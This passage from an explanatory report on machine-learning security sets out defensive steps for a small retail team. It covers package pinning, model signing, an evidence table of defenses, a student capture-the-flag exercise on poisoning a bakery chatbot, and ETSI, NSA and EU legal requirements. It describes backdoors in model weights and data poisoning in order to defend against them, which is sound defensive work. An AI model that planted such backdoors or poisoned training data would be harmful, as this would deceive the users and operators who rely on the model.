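OpenSSF released version 1.1 of its signing software in October 2025, with support for security keys that plug into a computer. It plans a second major version that can store many signed statements about a model, such as its test results and the model it came from, in one file. Software could eventually produce a bill of materials from these signed records instead of from a web page.

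Figures on the other checks are scarcer. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version, which suggests that many developers don't pin their packages. Liu and Tsai examined 198 repositories and found that only 19 specified which release of the compression software had been used on the model.

### Evidence for each check

The table below separates checks with evidence from those that rest on expert advice. A check has evidence if an experiment measured its effect, or if the details of a real attack indicate that it would have prevented or limited the harm.

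| Attack | Checks backed by tests or incidents | Checks backed by advice | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | Hashes; paraphrasing text before training | Recorded sources; screening | False claims present at collection |
| Sabotaged labels | Changes to training, in one image system | Access limits; relabeling a sample | A few targeted changes |
| Malicious package | Pinned versions; separate test and release processes | Short-lived credentials | A version that was malicious when pinned |
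| Fake publisher | Checking the account | Checking for the expected signature | A stolen account |
| Hostile code in a model file | Restricted loading; scanning | Isolated loading | Flaws in the loader; code in other files |
| Model changed after review | Fixed revision | Signing all files | Anything harmful already there |
| Backdoor in the weights | Backdoor detectors, with mixed results | Trusted publisher; behavioral tests | Triggers that nobody tries |
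| Altered input | Adversarial training, in one image system | Rate limits; logging | New alterations |
| Model extraction | None | Rate limits; logging | Queries from many accounts |
| Exposed server or stolen key | Firewalls; updates; limited credentials | Logging; rollback | Misuse of permitted access |

Signing falls between the two groups. Checking a signature reliably detects a changed file, but none of the incidents described earlier shows a signature stopping an attack. There is also a strong argument for isolated loading, since a program can't steal passwords from a machine that has none. Such advice deserves more confidence than a rule like verifying 10 percent of the training data, where the right figure could easily be 2 or 30 percent.

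### What the three-person team should do first

The retailer's team can't do everything at once, so it should start with the steps that give the most protection per hour of work. Suppose again that a break-in would take 1,000 hours to clean up. A step that lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by one percentage point then saves an average of ten hours a year. If pinning packages takes two hours and organizing the data takes 40, organizing the data would have to reduce the expected loss by 20 times as much to deserve the same priority.

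The times below are rough guesses for one small product, and they leave out maintenance.

| Order | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update the loading libraries and keep their protective options on | 1 hour |
| 2 | Pin all packages and set a cooldown | 2 hours |
| 3 | Check the model's publisher and fix its revision | 1 hour |
| 4 | Close the server to outsiders and limit each program's credentials | 1 day |
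| 5 | Test the model with reworded scams | 1 day |
| 6 | Load new models on an isolated machine | 1 day |
| 7 | Hash the finished model and check it before each start | 1 day |
| 8 | Add logging, rate limits and rollback | 3 days |
| 9 | Record and hash the data, and relabel a sample | 1 week |
| 10 | Try adversarial training | Several weeks |

The first four steps deal with the methods that attackers used in 2026, and the team could finish them in less than two days. Testing the model on reworded scams comes next because it handles fraud, and a customer who fools it gets money immediately. A team whose model only sorts photographs for its own staff could leave that step until much later.

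The lock file already lists the team's packages, and a short text file can record the model's revision and the sources of the data, so a bill of materials doesn't need a separate project. If the base model has a signature, checking it takes a few minutes and belongs with step 3. The team can use a plain hash for its own finished model, as long as an intruder who can replace the model can't also replace the hash. A signature is more useful when other people download the model and need to know who made it.

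Data checks come late mainly because they take a long time. If the team starts retraining automatically on customer conversations, any customer can add to the training data, so step 9 should come before the first retraining.

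## Training, responsibility and official requirements

Even quick security checks need someone who knows about them, has time for them and regards them as part of the job. The interviews suggest that many companies have no such person. To change this, Mink and colleagues recommend preparing people and procedures instead of adopting any particular defense, partly because attackers may soon find ways around today's published defenses.

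### Advocates, responsibilities and threat models

One recommendation is to have a security advocate, or champion: a member of the machine-learning team who cares about security, raises it in planning and talks to the security staff. An advocate could have helped the bank manager whose team had never worked with the security team. A company can hire someone for this role, or give time and recognition to an engineer who already does it voluntarily.

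An enthusiast may not know how to protect a model, so Mink and colleagues also recommend hiring a specialist. A company that can't afford one could teach a member of the security team enough about machine learning to take simple measures, such as removing sensitive records from the training data.

An advocate can also make it easier for everyone else to ignore security. Mink and colleagues want companies to assign responsibility explicitly, citing research on ordinary software in which developers left security to the designated expert. In the retailer's team, one person could approve new models, another could update the packages, and the third could read the logs.

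Threat modeling and other security checks should also be built into the project schedule, so that engineers don't have to take the time from other work. Threat modeling should include people from every stage of the pipeline. If the retailer had separate data, model and security teams, they could meet and find the backdoor attack that each would miss alone.

Mink and colleagues recommend that teams unable to judge their risk use lightweight monitoring of the running model. Monitoring doesn't reduce accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged, and it can show managers whether anyone is attacking. The records may contain customers' private messages, so they need protection too.

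The table below matches the main recommendations to the obstacles from the interviews.

| Obstacle | Recommendation | Evidence that Mink and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning and security teams work apart | Advocates and joint threat modeling | Advocates improved security habits in ordinary software |
| Nobody is responsible | Explicitly assigned tasks | In ordinary software, unassigned security tasks lost priority |
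| Deadlines are short | Scheduled time for checks | Some support from ordinary software |
| People never meet the subject | Required courses that also cover defenses | Seeing flaws made software developers think more about security |
| Teams can't assess their risk | Monitoring and testing toolkits | No trial |
| Defenses are hard to find and use | Protection built into common libraries | Participants asked for it |

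Mink and colleagues did not test any of these changes in machine-learning teams. The results from ordinary software may not carry over, because many software developers already knew about common flaws and how to fix them. An advocate in a machine-learning team would often first have to explain what the attacks are.

### Teaching students to poison a chatbot

Kakkad and colleagues tried to teach the subject with capture-the-flag exercises, in which players manipulate a computer system until it reveals hidden text, the flag. They paid 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University $50 each for a one-hour session with two exercises and a questionnaire.

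In the first exercise, students typed sentences into a program that sorted text into six categories of bakery product and retrained after every input. They had to supply enough good examples to raise the program's confidence above 80 percent in every category. In the second exercise, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot by sending it messages until it misidentified the best-selling cookie. Students had 15 minutes for each exercise.

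Twelve students solved the first exercise, but nobody solved the second. About half said 15 minutes was enough for the second, so lack of time probably wasn't the only problem. The first exercise shows how users can change a model that trains on their messages, but students solve it by training the model well, so it involves no attack. The results therefore provide no evidence that the students learned to carry out a poisoning attack, and the exercises didn't ask them to prevent one.

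The researchers mainly measured opinions. The students rated four statements before and after the exercises. Afterward, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security were unrelated, and more thought that capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and their support for using such exercises to learn security fell slightly.

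These students were also unlike most practitioners. The researchers advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, ten of the 15 students specialized in information security, and about 93 percent had played capture-the-flag games before. Only two listed AI as a specialty. The experiment can't show whether the exercises would interest a data scientist who considers security a separate field. It also had no comparison group, and the students answered the second set of questions in the same session, so any change in opinion may have faded within weeks.

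Voluntary exercises may not reach many practitioners. In the same paper's survey of 12 professionals, seven said they kept up with security threats to machine learning, most often through social media. None mentioned capture-the-flag sites.

A stronger trial would measure what engineers do when nobody has mentioned security. Researchers could train half of a group chosen at random, wait a few months, then ask everyone to add a downloaded model to a program and count how many load it unsafely. Suppose that 50 percent of untrained engineers make this mistake and training reduces the share to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the customary 0.05 cut-off, the researchers would need about

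(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

engineers in each group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen cut-off and the chosen chance of detection. A trial with 15 people could detect only an enormous effect.

### Security fields in documentation

Teams could also learn about security while they document their work. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes adding security questions to two widely known forms. The standard model card has nine sections, none of them devoted to security. The proposed tenth section would cover:

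- how attractive and exposed the model is to attackers;
- where the training and test data came from, and whether anyone cleaned it;
- what protective changes the developers made to the model;
- how many queries users may send, and what other limits apply;
- what security tests the developers ran, and the results.

The other form, a datasheet, describes a dataset and would include four new questions: whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, whether its creators took measures against attacks, whether a list of known successful attacks on it exists, and whether it will receive security updates.

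A form like this can prompt people to think about a problem before an attack. If someone on the retailer's team had to write down the maximum number of queries per customer, they might notice that there was no maximum. The answers would also help the next team decide whether to use the model.

But people often leave such forms blank. Liang and colleagues, whose study the proposal cites, found that fewer than half of the models they examined had a card, and fewer than 20 percent of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. An engineer who does fill in the form may guess at answers they don't know, and a public description of a model's defenses may help an attacker get around them.

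The proposed fields would also miss much of what went wrong in 2026, because they don't cover the file format, the packages a model depends on, or whether it needs its own code to run. A line on each would take less work to write than a description of adversarial training and would be useful to more teams.

Nobody had tested the new fields when the proposal appeared in 2025. It suggests a trial in which a company makes the fields mandatory for some of its employees, then attacks the systems built with and without the fields and compares how often the attacks succeed. The company would need to choose the employees at random, because teams that volunteered might already be more careful.

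### Voluntary standards and guidance

Official bodies have begun to describe what builders should do. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organization ETSI, sets out 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. Most of the requirements apply to developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who run it; and data custodians, who control the data. The retailer's three people would have all three roles at once.

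The standard covers much of what Mink and colleagues recommend. Organizations have to include AI in their security training, tailor it to each person's job, and teach developers secure coding for AI. Developers and operators have to analyze threats to their systems and rerun the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. An operator who chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing. Developers have to publish hashes of the model components they share and record how they obtained public training data. For scraped pages, ETSI recommends recording at least the web address and the time of collection.

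These requirements are voluntary. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the text, but adopting a standard doesn't make it law. EVS, the Estonian body, lists no related directive or regulation in its catalog entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard may still affect small companies through their customers, because ETSI advises organizations to check that their outside providers follow it.

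NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It is also advice, and it recommends ten practices, including hashes, digital signatures, access limits and a record of each dataset's origin. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review this advice.

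The agencies say that an organization that lacks the resources to check data collected from the open web should not use it until better ways to establish trust exist. As a partial safeguard, they suggest accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. That wouldn't help the retailer's team, since a genuine customer complaint usually appears only once.

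Two other pieces of the agencies' advice look weak against backdoors. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The agencies also say that a sudden change in a model's performance suggests an attack, while a gradual one suggests that the world has changed. But a backdoor may cause no visible change in performance until it is triggered.

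The agencies also recommend that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Certification gives suppliers a reason to check, but, like a signature on a model, it doesn't rule out poisoning the supplier has missed.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

Two EU laws impose duties on companies. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left many others in place. In the table below, a provider is an organization that offers an AI system or model under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its work.

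| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025 |
| Document the model and publish a summary of its training content | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Manufacturers of digital products | September 11, 2026 |
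| Mark AI-generated content, including in older systems | Providers | December 2, 2026 |
| Follow the high-risk rules in areas such as hiring and credit scoring | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
| Make products secure by design and by default | Manufacturers of digital products | December 11, 2027 |
| Follow the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

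The first five duties applied in December 2026. The literacy duty is the closest to a training requirement, but the July amendment weakened it. Companies have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). A company could probably comply with a course that does not cover malicious packages. Deployers of high-risk systems will have stricter duties to ensure their staff are competent.

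Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a company with its own branded chatbot counts as a provider, so the retailer would have to tell customers that they are chatting with an AI system. The retailer's fraud labels probably don't make the system high-risk, whereas the European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring and CV sorting among the high-risk uses. Companies in those fields can wait for the official standards, and those that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. Following ETSI's baseline does not appear to give companies the same presumption.

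The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with attacks. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who takes over a manufacturer's channel for releasing security updates, which is similar to what happened to LiteLLM. The reporting duty does not apply to a flaw that researchers find before anyone exploits it.

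Whether the act covers a piece of software can depend on small design choices. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* explains that software people use only through a browser is not a product under the act, so the retailer's chat window falls outside it. If the retailer put the same chat into a phone app for EU customers, the app would probably count as a product, along with the model server it needs to work. The act makes no exception for small companies.

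The law that will require products to be secure by default from 2027 exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from. Machine-learning teams rely heavily on open-source libraries, so it won't cover all the software where safer defaults would help them. Neither law currently requires the retailer's team to pin its packages or restrict how it loads models.

### Safe defaults or trained engineers

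Companies and library developers have to decide how much to rely on what engineers know. A safe default protects even people who have never heard of the danger. When PyTorch restricted loading by default, everyone who installed the new version was protected without taking a course. The restriction also blocked every harmful pickle model in a laboratory test, which is much better evidence than the change of opinion among 15 students.

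But the same restriction refused 96 of 254 harmless models. If an engineer's downloads resembled those models, the chance of at least one refusal in five downloads would be

1 − (158 / 254)⁵ ≈ 0.91.

Most engineers would soon have to decide what to do when a library refuses to load a model file. Someone under pressure may turn the protection off, while a trained engineer might look for a safetensors version of the model or open the file on an isolated machine. Engineers need less training when the default settings rarely block harmless files, so library developers should work on reducing false alarms as well as blocking attacks.

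Many threats also have no safe default. A loading library can't identify which customer reviews are part of a poisoning attempt or which reworded scams should count as fraud. Adversarial training reduces accuracy, so it would be a poor default. In these cases, someone has to understand the product and the people who might attack it.

Knowledge is also more useful than a setting against new attacks. An engineer who understands that a loader can turn text into function calls has reason to distrust a dataset's configuration file, even if they have only read warnings about pickles. But the IBM developers who had already worked on their agents' risks still struggled with extra work and unreliable protections, so a course is of little use without time to apply it.

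The evidence favors putting safe defaults before training, especially against hostile code, because defaults work immediately for everyone who updates. Training can then focus on the decisions that defaults leave to people. For the retailer's team, an hour might be enough to cover how to check a publisher, what to do when a loader refuses a file, and who may approve an exception. Whoever is responsible for the fraud model also needs to know how attackers reword messages and plant training data, and needs regular working time to test for both.
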